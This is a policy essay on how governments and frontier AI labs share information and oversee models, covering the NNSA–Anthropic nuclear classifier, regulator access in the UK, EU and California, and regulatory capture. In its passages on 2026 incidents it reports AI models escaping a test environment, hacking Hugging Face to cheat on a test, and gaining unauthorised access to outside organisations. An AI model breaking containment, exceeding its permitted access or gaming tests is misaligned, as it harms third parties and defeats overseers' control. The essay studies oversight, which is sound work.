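A company that shares information about an attack may worry that customers will sue it or that regulators will use the information against it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. As the law firm Wiley explains in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the act protects companies from liability when they share threat information or defensive measures with the government or each other, and includes protections on confidentiality, antitrust and regulatory enforcement. Some of what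 the labs know does not fit neatly within the act's definitions. Daniel thinks the definitions could cover much of what AI companies need to share, but wants Congress to update them.

The law is in force as of early December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress acts. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since then, between short extensions (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported in November that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision that stops officials from pressing online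 platforms to restrict speech.

### Building a nuclear classifier without exchanging secrets

The best-documented exchange of secret knowledge between a lab and the US government concerns nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, began testing whether Anthropic's model Claude would give away dangerous information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

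Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how, in 2025, the company and the NNSA went on to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or harmless. The NNSA used its tests to write a list of signs that separate questions about making a weapon from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts that the company generated from the NNSA's examples, and sent the agency the results. Officials checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. The NNSA could keep its weapons secrets, and the tests needed no conversations from Anthropic's users.

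The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 would have been harmless, which is too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts would still have about a 9 percent chance of getting all 80 right. In real use, harmful requests are rare. If, say, one in 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics were harmful, that classifier would raise about 300 false alarms for every real case.

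Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real traffic. News from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. But Anthropic has published no accuracy figures for real traffic. To protect users' privacy, the arrangement doesn't let the NNSA see their conversations, so the agency has to rely on Anthropic's judgment of how well the classifier works in practice.

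### Foreign campaigns to copy models by querying them

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, a rival does it without permission by sending a model huge numbers of questions and collecting the replies. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* says the copy could reach 80 to 90 percent of the original's performance with much less computing power, though that figure depends heavily on the tasks chosen. The isolated networks that protect weights don't prevent this, because the copier uses the public product as any customer would.

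In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were sharing detection methods and information about breaches of their terms of use to counter Chinese distillation campaigns. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the online commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Pooling this information helps because a copier can spread its questions over many accounts and several labs so that no single lab notices much, and can move to another lab when one closes its accounts. A lab can describe the pattern of activity to its competitors without sharing what any user wrote.

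The companies could do all this without the state, but they can only close accounts, and they may not know who is behind them. An intelligence agency might be able to identify the organisation responsible, and only a government can impose sanctions on it. There is little public evidence of government help. Executive Order 14409 lists protecting American intellectual property from foreign theft as a goal, but none of its instructions to agencies mentions distillation. Daniel wants Congress to add distillation attacks to the 2015 law, which would make it clearer that companies can safely report them to the government.

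This case may make voluntary sharing look easier than it is. Distillation costs the labs money and the culprits are foreign competitors, so every lab gains from exposing them. A lab has much less reason to tell its rivals or the government that its own model deceived testers or that its staff ignored a warning.

### When cooperation on safety looks like a cartel

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could talk about safety. OpenAI's chief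 executive, Sam Altman, had said that labs did not need to wait for one to work on safety.

Altman's view is plausible for most threat sharing. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak doesn't restrict what either company sells, and the forum designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about the pace of development, because an agreement to delay a model is an agreement to hold back a product. Exchanges about dangerous capabilities fall in between. A lab that tells its rivals what its next model can do warns them about safety risks but also previews its product, and they may adjust their release dates in response.

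Instead of granting a waiver, regulators could publish guidance on which exchanges they consider harmless. This would avoid giving a few very large companies a general licence to coordinate, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September. A waiver might offer more protection, but labs would depend on officials for permission to keep cooperating. If the aim is a slower pace, a law that imposes the same delay on every lab would avoid the problem, because the labs would not need to agree on anything.

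### How close the ties have to be

The nuclear classifier is the strongest evidence that sharing needs integration. NNSA staff tested Anthropic's models for a year before the two sides began building it, and the list they wrote for the lab would probably have been less useful without that experience. But even after a year, the agency gave Anthropic a list it had edited for people outside government. Officials had learned from the testing which releasable facts would be useful to a lab. This required a lasting relationship between two small teams, but neither needed to control, fund or employ the other.

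Anthropic has since sought deeper ties with the Energy Department. Its *Genesis Mission partnership* describes plans to give the department's scientists access to Claude, with support from Anthropic's engineers. This may speed up the scientists' research, but it is a different kind of cooperation from the nuclear work and would not obviously help either side warn the other about threats.

The lapses in the 2015 law provide another rough test. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in how much companies share, although the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. If he is right, companies that already know each other can share without firm legal protection, but newcomers need more reassurance. But this is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the law.

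None of these cases involves live intelligence about a foreign operation against a particular lab. For catching spies among the staff, sharing that kind of intelligence seemed to be the strongest reason for close ties. If such exchanges happen, they are secret. The public learns only of cases that both sides could safely disclose, so these cases probably make narrow agreements look more adequate than they are.

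### Objections to sharing

An agency that wants to protect its sources has reason to be wary of sharing warnings with labs, since an employee who hears a warning may be the spy it concerns. Security clearances for a few employees reduce the risk, but those employees may then be unable to tell their colleagues why a server has to go offline. The nuclear list suggests a partial solution, in which officials say what to look for without saying how they know. This suits knowledge that changes slowly, like weapon design, because officials have months to decide what they can release, but it is harder to do for a warning that will be out of date the next day.

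Another concern is that information will flow mostly towards the government. Gold Eagle gathers reports of unrepaired software flaws, and the NSA, which has a role in it, also breaks into foreign networks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs but doesn't forbid agencies to use the flaws first. A deadline for telling the software's maintainers and a published count of any flaws held back would help. Neither would solve the problem Moussouris raises, that a single collection of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

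Artificial prompts protected users' privacy in the nuclear case, but they can't replace real logs when investigators want to know who is behind a campaign. For that, a lab could give the government account details and technical traces, and require a court order for the conversations. Intelligence sharing could also threaten free speech. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs, and the classifier now searches conversations for them. A government could supply a similar list about protest or criticism of officials, and users would have no way to know. Senator Paul's complaint concerns social media, but it applies at least as well to private conversations with a chatbot. An independent verifier with access to the lists could check that they stay within their stated purpose.

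Officials could also use intelligence as a reward, by warning cooperative labs early and those that criticise the government late or never. These cases contain no evidence that officials have done this, but a lab can't easily tell that it has missed a warning that others received. Sending warnings through a body that passes them to all its members at once makes favouritism harder, but still leaves out non-members. The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, although it plans to share information with other frontier AI companies.

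Labs also worry that sharing information will expose them to regulation. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report. Banks face a similar risk with Gold Eagle, since their supervisors may come to treat the initiative as part of what they require, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). The forum represents companies that would rather avoid heavy regulation, but the effect it describes is real enough. If the legal protection for shared information is too broad, though, a lab could put an embarrassing fact beyond a regulator's reach by sharing it first. A narrower rule would bar regulators from using the shared message itself as evidence but let them demand the same facts directly from the lab.

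## What a regulator must be able to see and do to enforce rules

A regulator has to know roughly what information a lab has before it can demand it. Road-safety officials can buy a car, crash it and count road deaths without asking the manufacturer for anything. But frontier labs train, test and internally use their models before any customer has access to them, so officials who look only at the finished product will miss much of what they are supposed to control.

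### The information gap

Several of the most serious known incidents of 2026 happened during testing. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test they were taking (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. No customer took part in either case, so a regulator monitoring only public use of the models would have missed both.

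A lab also chooses its own tests, so it can make a model look safer without reporting anything false. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain break-in on 20 percent of its attempts. A lab that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 percent. If the lab allows ten independent attempts, the model will succeed at least once about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The higher figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, but a regulator who reads only the published percentage may not learn how many attempts the lab allowed. The lab makes similar choices about prompts, tools, time limits and model version.

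Most of the people who could spot such choices work for the labs or may soon join them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law by 13 authors for the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledges that the labs have much of the relevant expertise. By the time it came out, one author had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Another author had joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' incident reports. In Brussels, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

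Sometimes the lab itself doesn't know what its models did. In May, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software. Independent security researchers made this public in September and said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest of the researchers' account. If OpenAI couldn't confirm it, its own investigation had not established what its models did, and a regulator could not have learned this from OpenAI even if the company had been completely open.

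### What needs goodwill and what needs only a law

To enforce rules against a lab, a regulator needs several kinds of access and at least one kind of power. The law alone can provide some of these, but others work much better if the lab is willing to help.

| What the enforcer needs | What a law can do | Where the lab's goodwill still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Models, including unreleased ones | Compel access by a deadline | Getting the model to perform at its best in tests |
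| Logs and test records | Forbid deletion and compel copies | Finding the few records that matter among millions |
| Interviews with staff | Summon witnesses and protect them from dismissal | Hearing doubts that nobody has written down |
| Incident reports | Set deadlines and punish silence | Early word of minor or ambiguous events |
| Orders to change, delay or withdraw a model | Everything, if courts uphold the order | Advice on which change would work |

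A regulator can replace some of this goodwill. If it employs people who can run and attack a model themselves, it depends less on the lab's engineers. If misleading answers lead to heavy fines, managers have a reason to point out the records that matter. An engineer worried about a test result may also tell a regulator even when managers would rather keep it quiet, provided the law protects the engineer's job.

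But the fear of penalties that makes labs wary of government testers can also make their staff less candid. Managers will pass every question to their lawyers, and engineers who expect a court to read their messages will put less in writing. A tester on friendly terms with staff may hear about a strange result over lunch, long before a hostile tester would think to ask. This is probably the best argument for close ties between regulators and labs in enforcement, but it applies much more to noticing problems than to getting them fixed. A regulator can forbid a release without the lab's goodwill, and it can't rely on goodwill in place of that power, because an order matters most when the lab disagrees with it.

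### Access by consent: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute shows how much a government can do when labs cooperate voluntarily. The British government set it up in November 2023, around the time of the international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and said from the start that it would not be a regulator. Its technical staff test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, but it can't compel a lab to do anything. CAISI, its US counterpart, also relies on agreements with labs.

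At the summit, leading labs supported the idea that governments should test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Access then improved, and at the end of 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests they had run on new Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. So for about a year after the summit, a government with expert staff and political backing had to wait for the labs to give it access.

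When labs cooperate, they can provide very good access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the institute's testers unpublished details of its safeguards against biological misuse, and versions of its models without some of the usual protections. The testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to change its systems. A regulator with only legal powers might not have known these materials existed, or might have spent months arguing about whether the law covered them.

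The institute's record is therefore evidence that close technical cooperation helps find flaws. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because a lab that lets testers in usually intends to fix at least some of the flaws they find. A lab that has decided to launch a model regardless of the results can shorten the tests, supply an earlier version or stop offering access, and the institute can only object. As is usual when access depends on consent, its testers also risk losing access to the next model if they publish a damaging report.

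### OpenAI, METR and the three dismissals

METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, also relies on the consent of the labs it investigates. OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. US law did not require OpenAI to bring METR in, and the public learned far more from the report than from any regulator.

The arrangement looked less comfortable five weeks later, on 2 October, when Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that some internal material may have reached an outside AI safety organisation. The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, worked on safety. They gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI answered publicly on 9 October.

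*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which the company called a breach of trust. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the information was. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The three researchers also fear that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals has made other staff afraid to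 disagree openly.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a lab would struggle to protect its know-how if staff could share whatever they liked. Or the researchers may have done only what the investigation required. Either way, OpenAI wrote the rules on what its staff could tell the body investigating it, decided whether they had broken those rules and chose the penalty, and anyone at OpenAI who deals with an outside evaluator in future will know this.

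EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute about how staff may work with outside evaluators. A statute could settle much of that in advance by protecting employees' answers to an official inspector while leaving the company free to punish leaks to anyone else. Existing protections may not have covered these researchers' contacts with METR. California's law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, and METR is none of these.

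### Access by right: the EU's AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator legal power over frontier labs. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test and secure these models, assess and reduce the risks they pose to society at large, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives these reports and enforces the rules. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

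The Office's powers increase in steps. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order the company to make changes, and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the European market. The fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can do all this without the lab's agreement, although the act lets officials begin with an informal dialogue.

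The Office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent model developers formal requests for information on matters such as security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler recalls that supervision before then had been "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such companies, so this account comes from the side being supervised.

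The Hugging Face case then came close to testing whether enforcement depends on cooperation. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), relying on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Office went further and asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

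The companies cooperated first, but this did not produce enough, and legal power let the Office continue without funding the labs, sharing staff with them or supplying them with secrets. This counts against the strict claim that a regulator needs close ties even to begin enforcing. It doesn't show that the Office can finish enforcing. By the start of December, the Office had announced no fine, recall or order to change a model over these incidents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman warned in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but a warning is weak evidence that it will.

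### What Brussels could not see

The Office's questions also show how much it didn't know. It asked for all instances of a breach, so it evidently had no count of its own. OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, and the Commission confirmed this only after the outside researchers had published. OpenAI also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. OpenAI did report the Hugging Face hack, but Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

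The law's wording is part of the difficulty. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the Hugging Face hack arguably falls outside this definition. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this hack but that labs may not have to report future ones. Since specialists disagree about the most prominent case so far, a company that doesn't want to report a smaller one can probably find a lawyer to support its position.

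It is also unclear how far the act covers models that are still in testing. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company doesn't clearly fall under either the exclusion or the exception. The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out in the same article that the act is product law, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. Using the act's powers on unreleased models therefore raises hard questions of interpretation.

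The sanctions have a similar limit. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company threatened with a recall can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and now uses a different one. Pandit suggests a possible requirement to restrict internet access during tests, which would deal with the danger more directly. The act's articles on general-purpose models also don't expressly let officials search a lab's offices or question its staff. The Office's confidential whistleblower channel may partly make up for this, but only if someone inside the lab chooses to use it.

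### California's SB 53 after one year

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires much less. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give the state the right to test models or enter labs.

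*Trust but Verify* explains that lawmakers knew too little about AI risks to write detailed rules and didn't want to wait for a disaster, so they chose to collect evidence first. The companies decide how to manage the risks and disclose what they do, and the state checks. So far, the companies' part is much further along than the state's. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the labs write most of what the current rules make public. The incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders don't yet know what officials have received.

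The incidents of 2026 exposed a large gap in SB 53. The law counts an event as critical if death or injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, or from a developer losing control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts too, but only if it does so outside tests designed to provoke this and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met this definition. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls it a mistake that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

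SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is also narrow, so employees may not be able to fill the gap. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices something alarming in the logs may not be covered.

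Federal law is a weak fallback. Fischer and Presta note that the main US statute on computer crime applies to people who intentionally gain access without authorisation, which is hard to prove when a model acted on its own. They also report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by writing to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its model Gemini had hacked three companies, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

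California has started to respond with two laws on independent audits, which Newsom signed in 2026 (summarised by Moses). SB 813 lets the state accredit independent verifiers, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires labs to be audited. In September Newsom also ordered state agencies to advise on compulsory verification, auditors stationed inside labs, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. New York and Illinois will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours in 2027, but they use essentially the same definition of an incident, so labs still won't have to report most events.

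### Two explanations for thin results

The three arrangements differ in what they let the government see and in what it can do afterwards.

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | California under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | When the lab offers it | Can demand it | None |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours |
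| Power over a model | Advice | Can order changes, restriction or recall | None |
| Largest penalty | None | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

Neither regulator has achieved much yet. People who favour integration can blame a lack of cooperation, since a regulator at arm's length gets answers only to the questions it thinks to ask, from a company that reads its duties narrowly. The comparison with METR helps their case. METR published its findings about the Hugging Face hack within weeks because OpenAI had given it access, while the AI Office was still asking both companies basic questions in November. If they are right, giving regulators more powers would achieve little without closer cooperation.

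The other explanation is that the regulators have had too little time, staff and legal power. By early December 2026 the AI Office had been able to enforce the act for four months, and SB 53 had been in force for eleven. Benifei told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) also reports criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups complain that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on test results and the amount of computing used.

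The evidence on incident reports fits the second explanation better. OpenAI was already in contact with the AI Office when the Commission confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on RubyGems, so poor relations don't explain the missing report. A definition that plainly covered any unauthorised access to an outside system would have removed the excuse for not filing one. In the Australian case, OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its early findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A legal deadline and a named official to call would probably have been enough, and neither requires close integration. California's results support integration even less, because the state has no right to examine models and so can hardly attribute what it hasn't seen to poor relations with the labs.

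Cooperation matters more when a regulator has to interpret what it receives. Thirty-six people can't reconstruct how several labs test their models from documents alone, and they will work faster if engineers explain their choices. More staff would help, as would the power to rerun the tests. However, nobody has yet tried a well-staffed regulator with a legal right to full access, so we can't say how much it would still depend on cooperation. Outsiders also can't easily compare the British approach on this point, because much of what the UK institute learns from labs is confidential. It may have known about some of these incidents before anyone else did.

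Either kind of regulator would find it harder to detect events that the lab has missed. A reporting duty doesn't help if nobody at the company has noticed anything, and testers who visit before a launch won't see what an internal model did three months earlier. Someone would have to review the logs as they accumulate, and know the lab's normal work well enough to recognise what is odd. An embedded examiner could do this, as inspectors in banks and nuclear plants already do, and bills in the US Congress would introduce such examiners for AI. This would be a close tie, but it needn't depend on the lab's consent if the law sets who is sent, what they may open and how long they stay.

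## The argument that closeness destroys independent oversight

An embedded examiner who spends three years inside a lab will learn a great deal about it. The examiner will also have lunch with its engineers, hear about their deadlines and perhaps start thinking about a job there. People who hold the fusion critique expect the friendships and the job prospects to matter more in the end than the knowledge. Their argument has no standard formulation, but its parts fit together as follows:

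Premise 1: Oversight works only if the overseer is willing and able to act against the company it oversees.

Premise 2: Close integration gives the state and the lab common interests, staff, secrets and blame.

Premise 3: Having these things in common weakens the state's will to act against the lab, or its ability to.

Conclusion: Close integration defeats the oversight that it was supposed to make possible.

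Premise 1 is nearly true by definition when an overseer has to enforce rules. It is less true when the overseer only gives advice, since OpenAI acted on some of the UK AI Security Institute's findings voluntarily. Premise 2 is much truer of some ties than others. A ministry that receives incident reports shares a few secrets with the lab but no staff, while a ministry that owns the lab shares almost everything with it.

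The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because a regulator that is less willing to act may still do more good than one that knows very little. Suppose a lab has 100 serious problems. A distant regulator notices 30 and acts on 90% of them, or 27. A regulator with people inside the lab notices 80 and acts on 50%, or 40. If those people become so friendly with the lab that they notice 90 problems but act on only 20%, the total drops to 18. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the critique holds only if closeness reduces willingness to act faster than it increases knowledge. Most of the theory behind the critique concerns only willingness.

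### Capture without bribery

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few companies with a lot to gain from a rule will work harder to get it than millions of people who each lose a little will work to stop it.

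This theory does not require officials to be close to the companies, so it also supports a reply to the fusion critique: industries capture distant regulators too. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. Frontier AI meets all three whether or not officials are close to the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that understand the technology better.

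Distance may even make this worse, because officials who can't check what a lab tells them must either believe it or ignore it. But working closely with a lab doesn't guarantee that officials can check its claims. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether even the Pentagon, as a customer, can get the data it needs to check the proprietary systems it uses.

Closeness does add a route to capture that Stigler's theory leaves out. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that officials can come to favour an industry without bribes, threats or even realising it. They trust people they see as members of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. Kwak supports this idea of "cultural capture" with laboratory and field experiments. In one, Swiss army officers in training trusted members of their own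 platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another, players offered more money to people the experimenters had labelled stars after a trivia quiz, even though the label had effectively nothing to do with the score.

Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new US consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person worked for a bank regulator, and such regulators typically keep a team on the premises of large institutions.

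Status would probably favour the labs as well, since their researchers earn more than officials and work with models that officials have only read about. Group loyalty is harder to predict. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already care about the environment. Government AI testers may be more like the agency's staff, and many probably feel they belong to the same profession as the labs' safety researchers. Loyalty to that profession can also work against a lab's managers, as the dispute over OpenAI researchers' contacts with METR suggests.

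This theory's weakness is that it is hard to test. Kwak (2016) concedes this in a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because every regulatory decision has several possible causes and researchers lack data on officials' social lives. A critic can therefore attribute any lenient decision to cultural capture, and the regulator can attribute the same decision to good judgement. These explanations are even harder to tell apart in AI, where no authority has settled how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can measure how far a decision departs from an agreed standard.

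### Jobs on the other side

The prospect of a job is easier to study. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why it may influence an official more effectively than a bribe. A bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can reveal. An official can see the prospect of a job without any explicit agreement, by noticing which former colleagues the industry hired. There is some evidence that companies benefit from such hiring. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio) finds that US companies more prone to cheating are fined less often after they hire former regulators.

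The best-known evidence against Premise 3 comes from *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a study of Australian nursing home inspectors. It found three forms of capture that didn't reliably go together: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the difficulties homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes. Identification and sympathy were linked to hoping for a job in the industry, not to having had one.

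Yet neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how strictly they enforced the rules. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends mostly on the situation an inspector is in, and that banning movement between regulator and industry is a flawed remedy. De Chiara and Schwarz also warn that such bans have drawbacks. In AI the drawbacks would be serious, since so many qualified testers have ties to the labs.

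This finding is strong evidence against the claim that familiarity automatically makes officials lenient, but weaker evidence against the fusion critique as a whole. Governments have no strategic interest in the success of a particular nursing home, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of shared interests or secrets. The tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency. An agency can therefore become more lenient even if no individual inspector does, and a survey of the remaining inspectors would not fully reveal the change.

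### Conflicting duties, dependence and shared blame

An official with two duties may neglect one of them even without any sympathy for the industry. The economist Alfred Kahn observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance has to rely on the existing companies to deliver it, and so comes to identify the public's interest with theirs (quoted in an essay by Adam Thierer for the R Street Institute). President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help, and he worked with Congress to do so.

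Thierer tells this story as a warning about capture, but it also shows that an industry can capture one agency without capturing the whole state. A president and a legislature outside the arrangement ended it. Critics of fusion often treat "the state" as having a single set of interests, and Premise 2 looks weaker when separate bodies hold the different duties.

AI testing has already raised this question in Britain. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine the risks of military AI. But she warned against superficial checks that would clear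 systems before they were ready, and wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The UK institute depends on the labs' consent for access and now has a military partner with an interest in using the systems it tests, though neither fact proves that its tests have become less rigorous.

Dependence can also be mutual. Anton Leicht's *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on US policy, calls the relationship "co-dependent". The government needs the labs to do well because they support its strategic position and the stock market, and the labs accept a great deal of control to stay in the race. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, makes a similar point in the institute's *Did Sam Altman Accidentally Admit That the AI Bubble Is Here*, describing the government as "almost committing to underwrite this market no matter what". A lab that expects a rescue has less reason to fear its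 regulator. But a lab that needs the government's help also has more to lose by defying it, so dependence may make the state less willing to control labs even as it becomes better able to do so.

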